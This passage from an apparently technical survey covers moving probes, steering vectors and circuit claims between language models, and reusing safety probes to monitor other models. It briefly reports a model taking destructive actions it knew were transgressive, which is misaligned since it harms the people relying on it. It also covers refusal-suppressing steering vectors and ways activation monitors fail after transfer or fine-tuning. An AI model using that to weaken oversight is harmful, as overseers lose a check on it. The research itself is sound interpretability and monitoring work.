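When an SAE feature is transferred from network A to network B, its detector depends on the map from B to A, and its direction depends on the map from A to B. Probes behave like detectors and steering vectors like directions, so they need different transfer rules.

### Two rules for moving a direction

Let a and b be the activations of A and B at the same point in the same text, with one affine map fitted each way:

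b ≈ Pa + p

a ≈ Qb + q

A steering vector v changes a into a + v. The first map turns this displacement into Pv, because the constant p cancels.

A probe is a function that turns an activation into a score, w·a. To compute that score from b, replace a with its estimate:

w·a ≈ w·(Qb + q) = (Qᵀw)·b + w·q

Here Qᵀ, the transpose, is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. The constant w·q shifts all scores equally, so it affects an alarm threshold but not the AUROC. The rules are therefore:

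- steering vector: v becomes Pv
- probe: w becomes Qᵀw

Sadeghi and Becker credit both rules to Chen and colleagues.

Suppose A's first coordinate records how harmful a request is and its second records how long it is. B stores them differently, as b₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and b₂ = a₂. Then P has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and its inverse Q has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). In A, the vector (1, 0) is both a probe for harmfulness and a steering vector for it. In B, the probe and the steering vector are 63 degrees apart, so using the wrong rule to transfer either one gives a vector that is off by that angle.

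| Use in B | Correct rule | Result | Wrong rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, −2) | Reads a₁, harmfulness alone | (1, 0) | Reads a₁ + 2a₂, mostly length |
| Steering vector | (1, 0) | Raises harmfulness by 1 | (1, −2) | Raises harmfulness by 5 and lowers length by 2 |

If harmfulness and length vary equally and independently, the score from the wrongly transferred probe has a correlation of only 0.45 with harmfulness.

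The two rules agree when the map is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform change of scale, since transposing such a matrix undoes it up to scale. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that language models come fairly close to this case. For each word, they computed the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, and transferred these vectors between 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. They compared each transferred vector's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. At middle depth, the correlation was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with an unrestricted linear map. But the rules can differ greatly for a particular model, as Sadeghi and Becker's results for Gemma show below.

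### How far a transferred probe can misread

Write r for the error of the map from B to A on one input, r = a − (Qb + q), and e² for the average of |r|². The transferred probe's score differs from the original probe's score on the same text by exactly w·r. This can't exceed |w|·|r|, so squaring and averaging gives

root-mean-square misreading ≤ |w|·e

The comparison is with A's probe and not with the truth, so any mistakes A's probe makes transfer too.

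This bound is very loose at the accuracy real maps achieve. Suppose A has 4,096 coordinates that vary equally and independently, and the map explains half of their variance. The bound then allows a misreading about 45 times the score's normal spread, because it covers the worst case, in which the map's entire error lies along w. If the error were spread evenly over all directions, the misreading would be only about 0.7 times the normal spread. Running the same texts through both models and comparing the scores is better, because it measures the misreading directly and needs no labels.

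The bound is also an average over the data used to measure e. If some kind of input makes up a share f of that data, the bound for those inputs is |w|·e/√f. For an input that occurs once in 10,000 texts, the bound is 100 times weaker. For an input that never occurs, a low average error puts no limit on the misreading.

### Why there is no such bound for steering

In the example above, both maps are exact, so e = 0 and the transferred probe reads harmfulness perfectly. Now suppose B's later layers use only b₂. Adding the correctly transferred steering vector, (1, 0), then has no effect on B's output, even if the original vector controls refusal in A. Accurate maps don't rule this out, because their accuracy depends only on the activations at the cut, whereas the effect of steering depends on what B's later layers do with those activations.

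Knowing how sensitive those layers are helps only a little. If they magnify any difference by at most a factor κ, then steering B with Pv gives a result within κ·|Pv − u| of steering it with B's own vector u. But calculating this bound requires u, and transfer was supposed to avoid the need to find it. Steering also pushes activations to values that ordinary text may never produce, and even B's behaviour on ordinary text is a poor guide to how it behaves there.

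Armstrong and colleagues prove a bound on the angle between the expected transferred direction and the target model's own direction, assuming the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts. The bound depends on how well the map's training data cover the source direction. If the angle is small, the transferred direction will probably have a similar effect to the target's own, but that effect may be weak. For example, adding Mistral-7B's own refusal direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless prompts.

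### Probes and steering vectors between the same models

Chen and colleagues tested probes on one pair of models and steering vectors on another, so their results don't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker tested both on all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied the concepts of truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews.

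For each concept, they computed a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

where m is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives m itself. A smaller λ turns the direction away from dimensions in which examples of the same class differ a lot from one another, which usually makes it a better probe. Within each model, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the best steering directions were closer to m. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as m.

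Gemma's mean difference m was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it changed Gemma's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred a direction chosen for probing and, separately, m for steering.

Any steering vector looks powerful if it is added with enough force, so all vectors were compared at the same side effect. The side effect was the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

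The table shows each transferred direction's result as a share of the target's own result. For probes, the result is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. For steering vectors, it is the steering effect.

| Source → target | Concept | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | Truthfulness | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
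| Llama → Gemma | Truthfulness | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen → Llama | Truthfulness | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen → Gemma | Truthfulness | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Gemma → Llama | Truthfulness | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
| Gemma → Qwen | Truthfulness | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |
| Llama → Qwen | Sentiment | 89% | 84% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama → Gemma | Sentiment | 86% | −10% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen → Llama | Sentiment | 91% | 86% | 65% | 45% |
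| Qwen → Gemma | Sentiment | 91% | 17% | 70% | 28% |
| Gemma → Llama | Sentiment | 91% | 86% | 70% | 5% |
| Gemma → Qwen | Sentiment | 91% | 85% | 81% | 7% |

The correct rule did better in every row. With the wrong rule, probes moved into Gemma lost nearly all their value, and steering vectors moved out of Gemma had almost no effect. With the correct rule, probes kept 81–91% and steering vectors kept 44–93%. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases.

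That is only a tendency. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak transfer. By this rule, the probe transfers and the steering vector doesn't in only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Both transfer in two sentiment cases, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, and the other nine cases are inconclusive. All 12 cases come from the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

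The two percentages are also hard to compare because AUROC has a ceiling. A probe that separates the classes very well can lose a third of that separation and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of it and were ahead of steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The result was clearer for a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question, where probes were ahead in all six pairs on both measures. Probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC, while steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect on how often the model abstained instead of giving a wrong answer it was unsure of.

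Poor maps may explain part of the steering loss, since the maps fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text (13–47% of the variance against 48–70%). But poor fit can't be the whole explanation. Among the truthfulness maps, the two into Gemma fitted the concept texts best but gave the two weakest steering results. The probe moved from Llama to Gemma kept 89%, although the Gemma-to-Llama map it used explained only 15% of the variance on the truthfulness texts. A probe can still work when the map gets most of the activation wrong, as long as the map preserves one score.

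Transferred vectors can also work without matching the target's own. For sentiment, the vectors moved into Gemma were no closer to Gemma's own mean difference than vectors computed from shuffled labels were, but they still had 70% and 72% of its effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can differ from it in those directions and still shift sentiment as intended.

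### Better maps recover most of the steering effect

Armstrong and colleagues show how much the map's training data can matter. When they fitted maps on 5,400 ordinary questions, transferred refusal directions had on average 54% of the effect of the target's own direction. Adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless unlabelled prompts raised this to 102%. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews to the map's data raised a transferred sentiment probe's accuracy from 81.7% to 89.6%, about the same as the 89.5% average for the targets' own probes.

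When the map was trained on ordinary questions alone, the sentiment probe kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy and the refusal direction kept 54% of its effect, much as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. Adding suitable texts to the training data eliminated both losses. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ and Armstrong and colleagues never steered with their sentiment direction. Repeating Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with concept texts in the map's training data would show whether steering still lags behind probing.

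Armstrong and colleagues could use the rule for steering vectors to move their sentiment probe because the probe is a difference between two average activations. Moving those averages forward into B estimates B's own mean difference. This gives a good probe if B's mean difference is itself a good probe, which was true of most of their models but not of Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma. The steering rule finds B's version of a displacement, while the probe rule preserves the score that the source's probe would have given.

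### Steering a large model from a small one

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects their activations at some pair of layers. Their explanation is that such models learn the same universal features and that each model's activation space is a projection of one larger shared space. If so, a researcher could find a steering vector in a small model, with less compute, and use it in a large one.

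They tested this mainly by fitting a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens. In one experiment, they transferred a vector that suppresses refusal and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses to harmful prompts. Based on 15 responses at each steering strength, they report that the transferred vector had the same effect as the larger model's own vector.

The other main experiment used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would work in secret to achieve its goals. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with its own vector and with the one from the 2B model, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. The correlation between the two sets of preferences across questions averaged between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the topic.

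These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 9B model prefers some answers even without steering, and those preferences affect both sets of results. If neither vector did anything, the correlation would be exactly 1. A better test of whether steering transfers would compare the average shift each vector causes, with a random vector as a control.

Bello and colleagues also compared the feature dictionaries of SAEs trained on the two models. They used a linear map to predict the 2B model's 16,384 feature directions from the 9B model's, and describe the remaining error, about 114, as strong evidence for a shared space. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual in such SAEs, an error of 114 means that the map explained about 21% of the total squared length. A linear map from 3,584 unrelated coordinates would explain about 22% by chance (3,584 ÷ 16,384). A result near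 chance is unsurprising, because SAEs list their features in arbitrary order and the test paired features by their position in the list. Random matrices gave larger errors in the paper's comparison, but this could just mean that their entries were larger.

Two details of the method also differ from what the theory calls for. Bello and colleagues write the transferred steering vector as Pv + p, although p should cancel. Including p adds the same component to every transferred vector, regardless of the behaviour it targets. They also recommend joining layers at similar relative depth, but they used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and about halfway through the 9B model.

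The paper leaves open how large the size gap can be and whether transfer works between families. Later experiments have gone much further on both questions. Armstrong and colleagues used a refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B to steer Llama-3.1-70B and achieved 101% of the native effect. They also found no drop between families when the map's data included refusal prompts. *VERS* (2026) describes moving a direction from Qwen3 1.7B into larger Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened their reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, although the researchers had to tune the steering strength for each model.

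Reading was the harder part in that experiment. The researchers trained one tool to describe the 1.7B model's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33–39% on two larger models reached through linear maps. Describing a whole activation requires much more of the map than a probe's single score does, so the result doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker. But it does mean we can't assume that probes' advantage over steering vectors extends to every kind of reading.

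### Evidence of reading is not evidence of use

As a practical rule, being able to read a property in the target is no evidence that the target uses it. The XOR networks and vision transformers described earlier showed this difference between reading and use, and language models give further examples.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies a direction for how authoritative a source is, which can affect whether a model relies on that source or its own memory. Within one model, the researchers found the direction on questions about states and applied it to questions about countries, and vice versa. It predicted source authority almost perfectly on the new questions (AUROC of at least 0.995), but adding it had a negligible effect on the model's choice at every layer (0.038 at most).

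The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where changing it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe for whether a model took its conversation partner to be an expert worked best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36, where the property was hard to read. Someone who chose the layer for a stitch by how well the probe worked would have picked one where steering does nothing.

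Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, draw a similar conclusion about transferred probes, but on weaker evidence. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answers were correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. A large change was unlikely, because the probe had picked up little information about correctness.

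Some directions that a probe finds do affect the model's behaviour. In the experiment on true and false statements in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole probe direction from the activations changed the model's behaviour on 18% of the statements, while removing a few random features changed it on under 1%. A probe can therefore suggest where to intervene, but researchers still have to carry out the intervention in the target network.

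If adding a direction changes B's output, B's later layers respond to it, but B may never produce such a signal by itself. If removing the direction changes B's output on inputs where the property matters, and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't, B was relying on something along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues ran both tests for refusal. When the map's data included task prompts, adding the transferred direction had 102% of the native effect, but removing it from every layer had only 82%. When they fitted a separate map at each layer and removed each layer's own transferred direction, removal had 101% of the native effect, so the shortfall came largely from using one layer's direction throughout the network.

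## Why circuits need their own test

A stitching score can't depend on how the sender computes its activations. If a lookup table replaced the sender's early layers and returned the activations they would produce for each input, the hybrid's outputs would not change. The score also doesn't show which components of the receiver's late layers produced the output. The hybrid leaves out the receiver's early layers and the sender's late layers, so a circuit that spans the cut never runs completely within its own network during the test.

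Successful stitching at every layer would show more than success at one layer, because the two networks would have to pass through interchangeable states in the same order. It still wouldn't show how any layer computes its output. Finding that out requires intervening inside each network.

### Swapping one variable between two networks

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and overwrites part of the recipient's activations with the donor's. If that part holds a variable, the network should behave as if only that variable had changed.

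Grant trained small networks on a counting task that makes this easy to check. The network receives 1 to 20 object tokens and then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. If the recipient sequence has three objects and the donor has seven, replacing the recipient's count with the donor's should make the network produce seven response tokens.

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search, performs such swaps between networks as well as within them. It learns one rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, each with an overall scale. The aim is for the first k coordinates of the rotated activations to hold what the two networks share. A swap from A into B builds the vector

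b_new = Q_B⁻¹ [first k coordinates of Q_A a, remaining coordinates of Q_B b]

and B continues from there. Both networks stay frozen while training adjusts the rotations to produce the expected outputs. Training covers four kinds of swap: A into B, B into A, A into A and B into B. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction does worst.

Grant's method is stricter than stitching. A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations, whereas Grant's method replaces only some of B's, so the swapped values have to work alongside the rest.

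Grant's main objection to stitching is that the map can use directions that the sender doesn't use. Suppose A's activations record which kind of object came last, but A's late layers never use this. If B's late layers need it, a stitch from A to B can supply it, and the hybrid will succeed using information that plays no part in A's behaviour. Training a stitch does not discourage this, but training on swaps from A into A does, because overwriting a direction that A doesn't use has no effect on A's output.

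Grant acknowledges that this protection is incomplete. Suppose each network encodes the count twice, once in a direction it uses and once in a direction it ignores. With k = 2, the method could pair A's used copy with B's ignored copy and vice versa, and all four kinds of swap would work. With k = 1, the single shared coordinate has to be one that both networks use. Grant therefore looks for small shared subspaces. If k covers all the coordinates, the two rotations combine into an ordinary stitch.

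The difference appeared in experiments on pairs of GRUs, recurrent networks that update a running state at each token. Each had a state of 128 numbers and solved the counting task with over 99.99% accuracy. A stitch between them worked almost perfectly when it passed on only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four.

GRUs and two-layer transformers both solved the task, and their hidden states were fairly similar by two common correlation-based measures, but swapping those states between them worked poorly. The GRUs keep a running count, while the transformers recompute theirs from the earlier tokens at each step, so overwriting a transformer's state at one position doesn't reset its count. Neither accuracy nor correlation had revealed this difference in mechanism.

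Grant also found differences between GRUs trained on different number tasks. Some had to respond with the count modulo 4, others with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant could find and swap a single number variable within each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. In GRUs trained on arithmetic, the number of remaining operations was interchangeable with the object count in the counting GRUs. The running total was less interchangeable with that count, even when Grant restricted the total to the same range of values.

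A successful swap shows that both networks use a variable, but not how they compute it. The two XOR networks described earlier would pass the swap test with k = 1, because one direction in each carries the answer. Telling them apart requires testing an intermediate variable, such as network A's "both on".

### One model can have many circuits for one task

Looking for A's circuit in B assumes that A has one circuit for the task. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found that even interchange tests didn't single out one explanation. Several algorithms could pass the tests on the same network, and one algorithm could fit different subspaces of it.

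In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and each chose the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, about 4% of all those in either set and about twice the 46 expected for random sets of these sizes. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

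Only 11 connections appeared in every set found by the 20 searches. These 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP (the small network that a transformer layer applies at each token) and one attention head to the output. Cutting any one of the three in the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model can do the task without the complete chain. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. It is unclear why a second cut does so much more damage, since the first already breaks the chain.

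Some of this variety arises because the search required only that the circuit make the right name more likely than the wrong one. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method and required the circuit to match the model's full output probabilities, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6% to 34%, so some pairs of runs still differed in most of their connections. A search over thousands of connections may also find a circuit that the intact model hardly uses, much as task-loss matching can find abnormal activations that happen to work.

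Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but each also worked on the others' inputs. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the internal states for common and rare tokens were also interchangeable.

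To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. In six models where direct tests had confirmed that the rules used different components, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

They also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search had rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

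Heavy overlap can be just as misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within one model. With one common method, the circuits for any two tasks in Gemma-2 models shared 62–100% of their components, and those for Boolean logic and the John-and-Mary task were identical. A list of components found in both A and B might therefore contain only general-purpose parts that many tasks need.

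So checking whether B has the components on A's list would not establish whether the two networks use the same mechanism. A claim about B should describe the variables B computes and how they affect one another. Interventions can test such a claim regardless of which components are involved.

### What recurs across models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that contained it in varied settings and recorded which neurons were active in every prompt. A second set of prompts contained only the construct's keyword, for instance inside a comment or a string. Neurons active for the construct but not for the keyword alone counted as specific to the construct.

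Constructs ranked similarly in the two models by their share of specific neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But those neurons were in different places, with the signal clearest around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek for both languages. Wilam concludes that researchers have to locate such structure separately in each model. The size of the difference in location is less certain than its existence, because Wilam used the same activation threshold at every layer of both models, and activations may differ in scale.

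A stitch could hide such a gap. If someone joined the two models halfway through, a hybrid with DeepSeek as the sender would include both models' peak layers for these constructs, while one with Qwen as the sender would include neither. The two hybrids might score differently, but no one could tell why from the scores.

Wilam's circuits are sets of neurons, without the connections between them. Comparisons that include connections also find that relations between tasks are more stable than locations. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tested how well each task's circuit performed other tasks and grouped the tasks accordingly. The groupings were generally stable across five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite more specific successes from earlier studies, which found consistent circuits for the John-and-Mary task across sizes of Pythia, and attention heads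 for finding the next item in a sequence across several model families.

Any comparison between models needs a baseline from within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task in the same model shared on average 30–66% of their most important connections. On one variant's test prompts, its own circuit reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour, while another variant's circuit reproduced only 39%. A 40% overlap between a circuit in A and a circuit in B may therefore be no lower than the overlap between two circuits within B.

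### When agreement at one layer could extend backwards

There is a serious theoretical argument that a good match at one layer can reveal what happened in earlier layers. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It proves that, under certain conditions, agreement between two networks at one layer forces agreement at every earlier layer, down to individual units. If language models met those conditions, an exact match at a late layer would show that the two models computed that layer's representation in much the same way.

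Agreement here means that a single affine map turns A's activations into B's on every input, without merging any that differ. The proof is easiest to follow for ReLU units. Each unit puts a kink in the next layer's values where its input crosses zero. The affine map cannot remove these kinks, so if the two networks agree at the next layer, each kink in A has a counterpart in B at the same network inputs. When neither layer has redundant units, the matching kinks determine the units' inputs up to scale, so the networks also agree one layer earlier. Repeating the argument extends the agreement to earlier layers.

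The theory has some empirical support. Yamins and Nayebi point to experiments with recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more alike, even as the weights became more different. The theory is also consistent with the evidence that one model can have many circuits. Two networks with matching units would have the same large collection of possible circuits, but a researcher might extract a different one from each.

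The conditions are demanding, however:

- The task must make use of the units being compared, and no layer may have redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi think large models may use most of their units, but they leave measuring this to future work.
- The inputs must vary enough to reveal the kinks. The XOR networks escape the theorem because they agree on only four isolated inputs; at a = b = ½, one outputs 1 and the other 0. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so it is unclear how fully it satisfies this condition.
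- Training must avoid certain exceptional settings of the weights. These make up a vanishingly small share of all settings, but nobody has proved that training avoids them.
- The units must be ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated units instead.

Approximate agreement also weakens with each layer further back. If the error could double at each layer, its bound would be 1,024 times larger after ten. The real growth factors are unknown, and in practice the starting error is already large, as it was in Sadeghi and Becker's maps between language models. A stitch trained on task loss doesn't satisfy the premise at all, since it can work without the mapped activations resembling B's.

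Residual connections and layer normalisation also make it harder to step backwards through a transformer. Yamins and Nayebi match the MLP units of the two models, subtract their contributions from the residual stream, and solve for the stream as it was before the MLP. They then do the same for attention. The stream's coordinates needn't match between the models, since the stream has no preferred axes. The MLP's hidden units should match one to one, and attention heads should match in their attention patterns and outputs.

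The subtraction can fail when a unit in B matches one in A with the opposite sign. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the pair leaves t. If the MLP read the stream directly, t would be an affine function of the stream and would cause no problem. But the MLP reads the stream after layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales the result, so t is not an affine function of the stream. There may then be no affine map between the two models one step back.

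The table applies their counterexample to a stream with two coordinates. A's unit reads the first normalised coordinate, B's unit reads the negative of that coordinate, and each unit adds its output to both coordinates of the stream.

| A's stream before the MLP | A's unit adds | B's stream before the MLP | B's unit adds | Both streams after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (−1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
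| (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0 | (1.1, 0.9) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) |

After the MLP, the streams are identical, so a stitch there would be perfect without any map. Before the MLP, no affine map takes A's stream to B's. A's three states lie on a line, at positions proportional to −0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, but the averages of B's coordinates in those states are −1, 1 and 1. Yamins and Nayebi argue that such cancellations occur only at exceptional settings of the weights unless the architecture forces them. Their argument also requires other technical conditions, and they haven't shown that training avoids these settings.

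For a pair of real models, the theory is therefore most useful as a prediction that if the two agree closely at several successive layers, their individual MLP units and attention heads should match as well. A researcher can check this directly by looking inside the MLP and attention layers, rather than at coordinates of the residual stream, where the theory predicts no such match.

### Testing a circuit claim in the target

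Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that answers the question about Dallas by first working out the state and then its capital. Suppose someone wants to claim that another model answers it the same way.

1. Write the claim as a small causal diagram. Here it is city → state → capital. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this idea precise by treating an interpretation as a simpler causal model, in which each intervention on the circuit has a counterpart with the matching effect. The same diagram can then describe two networks with different components. Anyone who also wants to claim that the components match should state that separately.

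2. Check that the target can do the task. In Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, three small language models knew nearly all the separate facts in 20 two-step questions but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Questions that the target gets wrong can't show how it gets others right.

3. Locate the variables afresh in the target. Search its layers and token positions for the state, using one set of questions to choose the location and another to test it. A stitch can suggest where to look, but the variable may be at a very different depth.

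4. Swap the variable within the target. Replace the state from the Dallas question with the state from a question about a Californian city, and count how often the answer becomes Sacramento. Compare this with swapping random directions of the same size. Also swap in the state from a question about another Texan city, which should leave the answer unchanged.

Setting activations to zero is a poor substitute. When Yavuz zeroed 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model, the model's preference for the correct capital over a wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions had almost no effect. The values barely changed between questions, so there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital.

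5. Test the connections. Change the city to one in California while holding the state variable at Texas. If the answer stays Austin, the city affects the answer through the state. If it becomes Sacramento, the target has another route, such as the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the two-step route. Then change the state alone and check that the answer follows.

6. Swap the variable between the two models if the claim is that they represent it in the same way. Use a small shared subspace, include swaps within each model, and report the worst direction. A failure here doesn't refute the diagram, because two models can use the same variable in different formats.

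7. Extract the circuit several times if the claim names components. Vary the prompts and the random starting points, keep the connections that appear in most runs, and test exactly those connections. Compare the overlap between the source and target circuits with the overlap between repeated runs in the target, and with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

A test should also look for alternative circuits. In a second experiment, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons to change a model's answer to a two-step question. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of those neurons could each change the answer alone.

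8. Find out which inputs the diagram covers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to do this: swap the variable between every pair of test inputs, link two inputs only if the swap works in both directions, and look for groups in which nearly all inputs are linked. If the target uses the two-step route for large states and recalls the capitals of small ones directly, an average score would blur the two together, whereas the groups could separate them.

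## Reusing safety probes to audit another model

Suppose a team has spent months collecting a model's harmful, deceptive or mistaken answers, then trained and tested a probe to recognise them. If the probe also worked on the next model, the team wouldn't have to label thousands of new answers. An outside auditor could also use it on a model whose activations are available but whose behaviour nobody has labelled.

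*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports transferring probes for concepts such as toxicity and jailbreaking from Qwen-2.5-7B to four other models. The transferred probes used a map fitted on about 21,000 unlabelled texts and reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.97, often as good as probes trained directly on the target model with 500 labelled examples. However, toxicity labels describe the text, so they could be reused to train a probe on the new model. Transfer saves more work when the labels describe a model's own behaviour, such as lying, but the transferred probe is also harder to check in that case.

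### What developers use today

Probes already monitor deployed models, but the published examples were trained on the same models they monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Even on the same model, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes.

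Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each new model, report other kinds of internal evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features and attribution graphs, diagrams of traced circuits. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used emotion probes. According to *Emotion Probes*, an online summary of that system card, Anthropic computed them from activations on made-up stories whose characters feel a given emotion. In a later card, Anthropic used interpretability to argue that when Claude Mythos 5 takes some destructive actions, it is aware that they are transgressive.

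Transferring a probe from a different model is still at the research stage. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that developers typically build a monitor for a single model, because the monitor's decision rule is written in that model's coordinates. The closest practical case is keeping an old probe after the same model is updated, and even that is risky. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made frozen probes unreliable, and recommends rechecking them afterward by default.

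### Describing activations by their angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos ran the most extensive test of transferred monitors, and they did it without training a map. They chose a set of example texts, called anchors, and ran every model on all of them. They then described a model's activations on any new text x by their angles to the same model's activations on the anchors:

rⱼ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aⱼ) / (|g(x)| |g(aⱼ)|) )

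Here aⱼ is the j-th anchor and g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every model's description has 300 numbers, however wide or deep the model is, and the j-th number refers to the same anchor in every model. A probe trained on A's angles can therefore run on B's angles unchanged. Moschella and colleagues introduced these descriptions in 2023 and called them relative representations.

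The angles between a text's activation and the anchors' activations stay the same if model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's, but can change if they are a stretched copy. Suppose A's activations on two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its activation on a new text is (0.6, 0.8), which is at angles of 53 and 37 degrees to the anchors. If B's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, the angles don't change. If the second coordinate is instead three times as large in B, the angles become 76 and 14 degrees, although a linear stitch could undo the stretch exactly.

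Like a stitch, the method therefore tests the inference from similar representations to a shared finding. But it fits nothing to the target, so there is no map that could learn the task or exploit unusual activations. However, it requires the two models' geometry to agree more closely, at least in the combination of angles that the probe uses.

Reusing a probe on another model requires some kind of shared description of the two models' activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so a probe trained on the raw activations of one can run on the other. But probes for harmful content transferred this way had an average AUROC of 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

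### Transfer among models in the original pool

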